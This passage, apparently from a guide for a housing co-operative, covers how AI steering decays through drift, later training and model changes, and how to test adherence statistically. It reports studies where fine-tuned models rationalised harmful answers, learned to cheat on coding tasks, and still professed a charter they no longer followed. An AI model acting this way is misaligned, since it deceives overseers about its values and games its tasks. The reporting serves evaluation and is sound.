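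Drift continued to the end of these conversations, unlike in the experiments by Dongre and colleagues. Leins and colleagues suggest that a conversation about changing a flight keeps mentioning the flight, while nothing in a chat about school reminds the model of the symptoms of the student it is playing. A conversation with a member about arrears is more like the one about the flight. Playing a student with ADHD is also further from a model's default behaviour than offering a payment plan.

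### How later training overwrites a small intervention

An add-on doesn't change unless someone trains it further. The co-operative might do this next year with twenty new arrears cases, or a developer might continue training the underlying model. The loss in fine-tuning measures only the new examples. What the model learned earlier survives if the new examples also require it, or if the changes happen not to disturb it. Even unrelated examples can weaken it. The animal-welfare documents lost their lead over question-and-answer training after the model was trained on 5,000 unrelated examples.

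*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a very small number of conflicting examples can do much more damage. The researchers invented a job in which a model chooses crews for trading voyages, either by following a charter of seven rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, a downloadable model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about following the charter, and later on 8,192 sample decisions where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in the final test, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

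The researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the sample decisions, or 2 percent, with ones that put price before the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

Such a small share could have this effect because the other 98 percent fitted both motives, the charter and the price, equally well. Only the 164 conflicting decisions distinguished the two, and they all favoured price. The co-operative could face the same problem if it trained its assistant on hundreds of new examples in which privacy never conflicts with being helpful, plus a few in which an employee carelessly named a complainant. Those few might determine what the assistant learns about privacy.

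When the researchers asked about the charter in conversation, the overwritten model's answers still included the charter's rules and expressed a preference for following them over making a profit. A committee that checks its assistant by asking about the co-operative's values could miss the change.

Training only on the topic that has changed is also risky. In another test, the sample decisions covered only five of the charter's seven rules. The model learned those five almost perfectly but followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never seen the charter documents. To add new cases, the co-operative should go back to the original model and train it on all the current demonstrations together.

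### Why the laboratories report different results

After training a model on documents, developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Laboratories disagree about how well the effects of the earlier training last through this stage.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment on a model similar in size to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, after which the effects of the documents tended to disappear. Small differences remained on questions that closely resembled the documents, but the copies did not differ consistently in ordinary chat or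 in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On one test, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on good behaviour. The later training may not have erased all the effects, because some may have been too narrow to ever reach chat or agent tasks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon*, from November 2026, went further by rewarding gpt-oss-20b for breaking the constitution it had learned. In one case, the model was rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 rounds of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, and the models trained on a constitution did so for 60 percent. After 120 rounds, there was almost no difference. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other requests only slowed the change.

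In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models trained on a constitution first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. Putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the earlier refusals. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference either, although it had helped in the experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues.

Some effects of the earlier training survived. When the researchers rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models trained on a constitution learned to cheat on those tasks. But on a different kind of task, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. They also mostly kept an arbitrary preference for certain cheeses. Their preference for American companies often faded, even when the later training didn't reward anything that conflicted with it.

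Steering held up much better in Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why", where Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. But they had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training reinforced the same behaviour as the constitution. They don't claim that the constitution would protect a model that later training rewards for cheating.

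The direction of the later training therefore explains much of the disagreement. A lesson can last when later rewards support it, may fade when they are unrelated to it, and is overridden when they favor the opposite. The charter experiment supports this because the researchers changed only the direction of a few examples. The laboratories' experiments also used different models and documents, so direction may not explain all of the disagreement.

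### What survives a new base model

A LoRA add-on changes particular weights by particular amounts, so it fits only the model it was trained on. The next generation of that model may not have matching layers to attach it to. Qwen3 1.7B has 28 layers, while its successor, Qwen3.5 2B, has 24, and three quarters of those use a different kind of attention.

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured what people lose when their model is replaced. They used the film histories of 19 people, who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films, about as many items as the co-operative has cases. When the researchers replaced the model and used only a general add-on for tagging films, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another. After they trained a new add-on on each person's tagged films, accuracy was more than 2 points higher than before the upgrade.

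Copying the old add-on didn't work well even when it fitted the new model. The researchers moved it to an updated version of Qwen3 4B with the same structure but different weights. It loaded normally, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 23 percent of the previously correct answers became wrong. At that rate, if the co-operative's assistant had matched 80 of the 100 held-out verdicts, it would get about 18 of those 80 wrong after the move. Other answers might improve, so the committee should again compare the results case by case.

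An old add-on may still be useful after the model is updated. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on new subjects and then attached an add-on trained for the original version. On a test of general knowledge, the updated model did better with the old add-on than without one, but not as well as the original model with the same add-on. The researchers also developed a way to train a new add-on starting from the old one, which restored good performance up to 8.9 times as fast as other methods. This speedup matters most to companies with thousands of add-ons. The researchers cite an estimate that retraining one add-on takes about four hours on a powerful graphics processor, which a single community could probably afford.

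A community that has lost its verdicts but kept the old model can still train a new add-on from that model's outputs. Chen and colleagues had the old model tag films again, recorded the probability it gave each tag, and trained a new add-on to reproduce those probabilities. The new add-on came within 1.7 points of one retrained on the real labels, but for writing headlines, retraining on the real labels worked better. The new add-on also reproduces the old model's mistakes, so the co-operative should keep its original verdicts and demonstrations. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes converting add-ons between families such as Qwen and Llama without any data, but when Chen and colleagues tried one published conversion method, it performed poorly.

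Rules and cases need no conversion for a new language model, because any language model can read them. They may still affect the new model differently. In *MedConstBench*, the WHO's guidance suited most models but made one worse. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the answers before switching, and the co-operative's cases are well suited to this. If the co-operative also changes the embedding model used for retrieval, it has to recompute the embeddings of all its stored cases, which is quick for 200 cases. With a steering vector, it would have to recalculate the vector for the new language model from the original pairs and choose the layer and strength again.

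### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing the service that let customers fine-tune its models. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quotes an email in which the company says it is "winding down" the platform. The dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, and from a later update of that list.

| Date | Change |
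|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| October 23, 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

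In May, OpenAI promised to keep running existing fine-tuned models until it retired their base models. On October 14, it announced that it would retire the four base models in the last row. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini on January 5 will be able to use the result for nine days. The co-operative can't start fine-tuning there because it has never done so before.

OpenAI gave three months' notice for those four models. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown, but a co-operative shouldn't count on that.

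Text can disappear too if the only copy is on a provider's platform. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the date to shut down its service for storing reusable prompts and its tools for storing and running tests. Customers can copy their prompts into their own software. The co-operative should keep its rules, cases and test results in its own ordinary files.

### Weights a community can keep

Nobody can withdraw a model file that the co-operative has downloaded. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and an add-on with 16.8 million parameters takes up about 34 megabytes. The co-operative should store the exact version of the base model with the add-on, because even a minor update to the base model can make the add-on work less well.

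Running a model on members' own devices gives a community control only if it can decline updates. Chen and colleagues note that the model Apple supplies with its devices changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and that, according to Apple's documentation, each add-on works with only one version of the model.

Keeping the weights also lets the co-operative choose when to upgrade. It can run the old and new models side by side for as long as it likes, and use the old one to help train its replacement. But someone has to maintain or rent a computer, and the old model keeps its weaknesses while commercial models improve. For a community without a technical volunteer, a commercial model with the rules in its prompt may be easier to maintain, even if the provider replaces the model every year.

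### When members change their minds

Steering can also go out of date because the community changes. If a tenth of the co-operative's members leave and are replaced each year, about 41 percent of members five years after the original vote will have joined since then. An assistant that still follows the old verdicts perfectly may be wrong about what members want.

Suppose members vote to give formal notice to anyone who has broken two payment plans, instead of offering a third. Of the 200 steering cases, 30 concern arrears, and 12 of those need a new verdict. The times below are based on two minutes to reread each case and half an hour to write each new sample answer.

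| What the co-operative revises | Members' work after the vote | Technical work |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the prompt | Agree on one sentence | Replace the text |
| The case store | 1 hour to reread 30 cases and correct 12 | Replace the verdicts |
| A model fine-tuned on demonstrations | 7 hours to reread 30 cases and rewrite 12 sample answers | Train again from the original model and repeat all the tests |
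| A model trained on synthetic texts | Revise the rule and check a new sample | Replace at least 120 of the 2,400 texts, train again and repeat all the tests |

The first two changes can take effect the same day. They have to happen together, because a new rule next to twelve old verdicts gives the assistant contradictory instructions. A fine-tuned assistant will take longer to update. Adding the new rule to its prompt in the meantime may work for a small change, but in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, restating the constitution did not undo what later training had taught. Until the new add-on is ready, it would be safer to switch off the old one and use the original model with the new rules.

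The 100 held-out cases need the same review. If six of them still have the old verdict on broken payment plans, an assistant that follows the new policy will score six points lower on adherence.

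## What a few hundred cases can verify

Suppose the steered assistant matches the members' verdicts on 90 of the co-operative's 100 held-out cases. Those cases are a sample of all the questions members might ask, and a different 100 could have produced 85 matches or 94. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range that allows for this chance variation. If the co-operative repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the assistant's true adherence rate.

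### The uncertainty around 90 matches

The best-known formula takes the share of matches p among n cases, then adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works well with thousands of cases but badly with a few dozen. The Wilson interval, which *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends for small tests of AI agents, is more reliable:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

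For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96.

| Matches | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84 to 96% | 83 to 94% |
| 18 of 20 | 77 to 103% | 70 to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100% | 84 to 100% |

The simple formula for a confidence interval can give impossible values, and after a perfect score its interval has zero width, as if the assistant never made mistakes. *LatentMD* (2026) points out that even 180 successes out of 180 give a Wilson interval of 97.9 to 100 percent.

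The second row could describe a minority concern, such as 20 cases involving members who work nights. With only 20 cases, the community can't tell whether the assistant is wrong on 3 percent of these members' questions or on 30 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova's *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) checked both formulas on simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson intervals performed well even on much smaller tests.

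Both formulas assume that the test cases are typical of members' future questions. The cases in the co-operative's file probably aren't, because easy questions rarely reach a committee. The assistant may therefore do better on everyday questions than on the test.

### Serious failures that haven't happened yet

Some failures, such as naming a complainant, matter even if they are rare. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n separate cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so after n cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

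If the co-operative finds no serious failures in 100 cases, the rate could still be about 3 percent, or about 150 serious failures a year at 100 questions a week. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 cases with no serious failures. A single failure among them raises the limit to 1.6 percent. The 3 percent and 1 percent limits come from the rule of three, which is for samples of more than 30. For 20 privacy cases with no serious failures, an exact calculation gives a limit of 14 percent.

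The co-operative doesn't need 300 new verdicts for this test. Its confidentiality rule already settles most requests for a complainant's name, so members can write 300 varied requests or have a model draft them. The result will apply only to requests like those, so if all 300 are single messages, it won't show how the model responds to a member who argues for an hour.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

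To find out whether retrieval improves on the rules alone, the co-operative should run both versions on the same cases, so that a hard set of cases lowers both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that this pairing adds precision without requiring more cases.

McNemar's test compares two versions using only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong, since the rest don't help the committee choose between them. If a 100-case test has 20 such cases and retrieval gets 15 of them right, it leads by 10 percentage points. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. For a split of 14 to 6, the chance is about 12 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent limit for calling a difference statistically significant.

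These figures come from the mid-p form of the test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this form for comparing two versions on 15 to 100 cases. The exact form is more conservative, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that it misses considerably more real differences.

The number of cases the co-operative needs depends on the difference d it wants to detect and on the share q of cases where only one version is right. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula from a 1987 paper by Connor:

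n = (1.96√q + 0.842√(q − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.842 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of size d, at 80 percent.

| Share of cases where only one version is right | Cases to detect 10 points | Cases to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 312 |
| 20% | 155 | 626 |
| 30% | 234 | 940 |

With 100 cases and 20 percent disagreement, the co-operative can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Researchers with more data face the same problem. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of selecting video frames on 200 questions. The methods disagreed on 35 questions, so the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more.

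The committee won't know the disagreement rate in advance. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) discusses medical trials in which researchers estimate this rate partway through without looking at which treatment is ahead. One member of the co-operative could likewise count the disagreements in the first 50 cases and report only the total, so the committee can decide how many more to judge.

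Comparisons within a single topic are rarely worth making. If the two versions disagree on 4 of the 20 privacy cases, retrieval would win all four 6 percent of the time even if the versions were equally good. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark, has about 26 test items per language, so it doesn't rank systems by language. To meet its stricter standard, two systems that disagree on a quarter of the items would need to be 34 points apart. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, reports only intervals for topics with 30 to 40 pairs of cases and tests for significance across all topics together.

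A model may also answer the same question differently each time. Asking it several times and averaging the answers reduces this noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, asking each model every question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. That example assumes that answers vary a lot. Repeating questions also can't make up for having too few different ones.

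Brazilek and Tidmarsh ran their 26 questions about animals 30 times and reported a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of about 0.3 points. That figure mostly measures how much the score would vary if they asked the same questions again. If the average scores of individual questions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for a new set of 26 questions would be about 5 points.

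### What makes these figures too optimistic

All these formulas treat each case as separate evidence. If five of the cases are about the same barking dog, the assistant will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. Suppose the 100 cases form 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 cases then contain only as much information as about 33 separate ones (100/(1 + 4 × 0.5)), and the interval around 90 percent widens to 75 to 96 percent.

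Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Different wordings of one question also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps them together when it estimates uncertainty. The co-operative can average the results within each group and count the group as one case.

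Testing many versions on the same cases also inflates the best score. Suppose the committee tries 20 wordings of its rules, each with a true adherence rate of 80 percent. If their errors are unrelated, luck will raise the best score to about 87 of 100 cases. Different wordings usually fail on many of the same cases, so the real effect would be smaller. Still, Arawjo found that choosing whichever of eight prompts scored highest on 20 support tickets led to the wrong choice 43 percent of the time.

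The co-operative can choose between wordings using its 40 spare steering cases instead of the held-out cases. If it compares eight versions on the held-out cases, it will make 28 pairwise comparisons and should expect some differences to appear real by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can correct for the number of comparisons.

Disagreement among members limits the score an assistant can reach. If members split 55 to 45 on 20 of the 100 test cases, an assistant that always gives the majority's answer would still miss about eight of the seven-member panels' verdicts, and a second set of panels would match the first on only about 90 cases. An assistant that matches 90 verdicts may therefore do as well as another panel would. To find out, the co-operative can have new panels judge some of the test cases again.

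The score can also be too high because the held-out cases resemble the steering cases. Suppose 60 of the 100 held-out cases closely match a steering case, and the assistant gets 57 of those right, or 95 percent. It gets 33 of the other 40 right, or 83 percent. The overall score of 90 percent would then overstate how well it handles new topics.

Researchers try to prevent this when they design a test. *VASTU* took the labelled comments in its prompts from different discussion threads than the test comments, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested on scenarios that did not appear in their training data. The co-operative should keep all the cases from one dispute together, in either the steering set or the test set.

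### Having a model judge the answers

A second model can judge whether answers match the members' verdicts much faster than members can by reading each one. This is easier on a held-out case, where the model can see the verdict and only has to check the answer against it, than on a new question, where it also has to work out what members would want.

The share of answers a judge accepts is a biased estimate of adherence. Its sensitivity s is the share of good answers it accepts, and its specificity c is the share of bad answers it rejects. If the true adherence rate is a, the judge accepts

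p = a × s + (1 − a)(1 − c)

Suppose s is 0.95, c is 0.70 and the assistant's true adherence is 70 percent. The judge will accept 75.5 percent of the answers. If the co-operative knows s and c, it can reverse the calculation:

a = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with an interval that also accounts for uncertainty in s and c. The co-operative would have to estimate s and c from answers that both its members and the judge model have graded.

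Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against reusing the same estimates of a judge's error rates for different models. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the assistant's adherence from 70 to 66 percent but makes its replies more courteous, and the judge now rejects only half of the bad ones, accepting 79.7 percent of all replies. Correcting that figure with the old specificity gives an adherence of 76 percent, so adherence appears to have risen by 6 points when it actually fell by 4.

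This can happen with real models. Fiedler measured each judge's quality as s + c − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.09 judging one model's answers and 0.38 judging another's. Using one correction for both models in biology gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

### Correcting the judge with human grades

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic dilemma: a judge's grades are biased, but a small set of human grades is imprecise. In prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, researchers combine the two. They subtract the judge's average error, measured on answers that people have also graded, from its average grade on the other answers. The 95 percent interval is

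estimate ± 1.96√(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where n is the number of answers people graded, N is the number only the judge graded, V₁ is the variance of the judge's errors and V₂ is the variance of its grades.

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions over ten weeks. Members grade 100 answers chosen at random, and the judge grades all 1,000.

1. Among the 100, the judge accepts 8 answers that members rejected and rejects 3 that they accepted. On average, it is 5 points too generous.
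2. It accepts 85 percent of the other 900, so the corrected estimate is 80 percent.
3. V₁ is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075, and V₂ is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275.
4. The margin is 1.96√(0.1075/100 + 0.1275/900), or 6.8 points, so the interval is 73 to 87 percent.

Without a judge, if members had accepted 80 of their 100 answers, the same kind of interval would have a margin of 7.8 points. The judge's 900 extra grades therefore reduced the margin by only one point. Even with unlimited grades from the judge, the margin would be 6.4 points, because V₁/n depends on the number of human grades.

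Arawjo gives a formula for how many human grades the combined data are worth:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

N is the total number of answers, including those that members graded, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.397, so the 100 human grades combined with the judge's give about as much precision as 156 human grades alone. With this judge, that figure can't exceed about 166, however many answers the judge grades. To get this benefit, the co-operative has to weight the judge's grades by how well they match people's, as *PPI++* (2023) does. Without such a weight, a poor judge can make the interval wider than human grades alone would.

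In Arawjo's simulations, a judge was worth using when ρ² was at least 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each version and sets a minimum of 15. People should grade a random sample of the answers and should not use those answers to improve the judge's instructions, since this would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are.

A judge whose grades agree closely with people's can still need correction. In an example with partly simulated data, Arawjo imagines a student comparing two prompts for giving feedback on 60 practice interviews. The judge is biased towards long replies, so its grades show no difference between the usual prompt and one that asks for plainer, shorter writing. The student then grades 15 replies from each prompt, and the judge's grades agree closely with the student's, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the corrected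 estimate puts the plainer prompt ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true difference in the simulation was 1.5 points.

### How well judges match community members

The little direct evidence on how well a model can stand in for a community's members isn't encouraging. The best prompted model in *VASTU*, GPT-4o, had an AUROC of 0.62. Because it answered only yes or no, its s + c − 1 was 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 0.24. The community valued half the test comments, so ρ² was at most about 0.14, which is too low for the judge to be worth using by Arawjo's standard.

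Newer models also have difficulty. In the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of at most 0.60 on random posts. Several judges may do better than one, as the panels in *MedConstBench* did.

These results may underestimate a judge that is given the members' verdict. In *VASTU*, GPT-4o had to guess what each community liked, which is much harder than checking whether a reply withholds a name. The co-operative should measure its judge separately on clear actions, like withholding a name, and on qualities such as respect, where the judge will probably make more mistakes.

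### A test plan for 300 cases

The co-operative first has to decide how many of its 300 cases to use for testing. The table assumes that 90 percent of the test cases match and that one version is right and the other wrong on 20 percent of the test cases.

| Steering cases | Test cases | 95% interval | Smallest difference it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 79 to 96% | 17 points |
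| 200 | 100 | 83 to 94% | 12 points |
| 100 | 200 | 85 to 93% | 9 points |

A community that only puts rules in a prompt can keep 200 cases for testing. If it also wants to fine-tune, 200 for steering and 100 for testing is a reasonable compromise. Either way, it should keep cases from the same dispute in the same set and split the disputes at random within each topic, so that both sets include cases about noise, privacy and arrears.

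With retrieval, the same case can both guide the assistant and test it. The software removes one dispute from the store, asks the assistant about it, puts it back and moves on to the next. This tests the assistant on all 300 cases, as long as nobody used them to write the rules or choose the settings.

Before the test, the committee should write down which comparison matters most, what counts as a serious failure and what score would be good enough. The main test compares the assistant unsteered, steered with the rules, and given a placebo prompt. The placebo could be laundry room instructions of the same length as the rules, instead of the random adjectives Balaji and colleagues used. If the laundry instructions raise adherence as much as the rules do, the content of the rules isn't responsible for the gain.

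| Part of the test | Questions | Versions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | 100 cases | Unsteered, placebo, steered | 300 |
| Paraphrases | Two new wordings of each case | Steered | 200 |
| Long conversations | 30 of the cases, asked in the twentieth message | Steered | 30 |
| User pressure | 30 of the cases, followed by three objections | Steered | 30 |
| Unrelated abilities | 50 everyday tasks | Unsteered, steered | 100 |

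Members can read the 360 answers to the held-out cases, long conversations and pressure tests in six hours, at a minute each. They should see the answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote each one. A judge can grade the other 300 answers, which come from the paraphrases and the everyday tasks, and members can check a random 30 from each of those two sets in another hour.

One paraphrase could be angry and the other very short. If the decision changes with the tone, the assistant may be treating members differently based on how well they write. The long conversations test for drift, so they should include distressing subjects as well as routine ones.

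In the pressure test, the member might first plead, then claim that the committee has agreed, and then repeat the request. The assistant might abandon the right decision in five cases and never correct a wrong one. If both kinds of change were equally likely, the chance that all five would be for the worse is about 3 percent. The co-operative should also include some conversations in which the member supplies a new fact that should change the answer, such as proof that the complainant agreed to be named, because otherwise an assistant that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

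*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also recommends two checks on the test. One is to compare two runs of the same version. If they disagree on 8 of 100 cases, the co-operative can expect about that much disagreement even when nothing has changed. The other is to test a version with a known fault, such as an instruction to name complainants. If its privacy score doesn't fall, something is wrong with the test or the judge.

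### When to run the tests again

The co-operative should repeat the tests whenever it changes the base model, the rules, the case store or the training data, and after any serious failure. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so a monthly check of 30 questions is useful even when the co-operative has changed nothing, although so few questions can reveal only a large drop in performance.

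After an update, members mainly want to know that the assistant hasn't become worse. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because the test may have been too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for checking that a changed model stays within a margin m of the original:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842)√q / m)²

Here q is again the share of cases where only one version is right. If the two versions are really equally good, this many cases give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a loss larger than m. When q is 20 percent, it takes 124 cases to rule out a loss of more than 10 points and 495 to rule out more than 5. With its 100 held-out cases, the co-operative can rule out only a loss of more than about 11 points.

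The held-out cases also become less useful each time the committee looks at the failures and adjusts the rules. New disputes can replace them. If members judge 50 new cases a year, the co-operative should use them for testing first, since they can't have influenced any earlier version of its rules or training data. The oldest test cases can then move to the steering set.
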